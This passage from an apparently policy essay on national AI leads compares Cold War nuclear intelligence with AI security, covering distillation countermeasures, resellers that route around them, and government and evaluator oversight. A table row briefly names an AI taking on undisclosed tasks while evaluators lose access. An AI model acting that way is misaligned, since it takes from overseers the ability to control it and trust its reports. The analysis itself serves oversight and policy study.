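| The leader relies too much on secrecy | Its forecasts depend on the rival lacking one ingredient, and analysts explain away evidence that it has it | The CIA rejected the Bitterfeld evidence because it thought the Soviets had too little uranium |
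| The leader delays too long | The months of lead remaining fall below the months needed to set up a deal or install repairs | The CIA still expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 when it was weeks away |
| The holder abuses it | Evaluators lose access, fewer people approve uses, or the AI takes on tasks that nobody disclosed | Truman kept the bombs in civilian hands partly to prevent this |

Better security may stop a rival from catching up by theft but not by its own work, and the two can look the same in test scores. Companies can begin to tell them apart by restricting access and watching whether the rival keeps improving. Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning, uses software to flag attempts at copying, and checks any reasoning that customers send back to its models. According to ChinaTalk, the company says early evidence suggests that these measures together have cut the data that distillers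 collect by between 90 and 99 per cent. If Chinese models kept improving at the same rate after that, copying was probably less important than the Institute for Progress estimated.

The test is imperfect because attackers find ways around such measures. ChinaTalk describes resellers who give Chinese users access to Anthropic's models through other countries, and some of these resellers sell the users' questions and the models' answers as training data. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect coding, the skill AI research needs most, because customers can still see the code and the steps the model took.

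Abuse is the hardest to detect from outside, since the people responsible control the evidence. Lifland supports Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block dangerous models, including ones a company uses only internally. That would help against a reckless company, but not if the government itself were misusing the AI. Evaluators would then need a way to report to Congress or the courts as well as to the president.

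Delay is easier to recognise, but a leader has the least incentive to look for it. In the example above, the leader had to make the offer by the end of month two for inspection to be working when the rival caught up. When the offer was due, the leader would still have been four months ahead, and its advisers could have argued that waiting for one more model would improve the terms.
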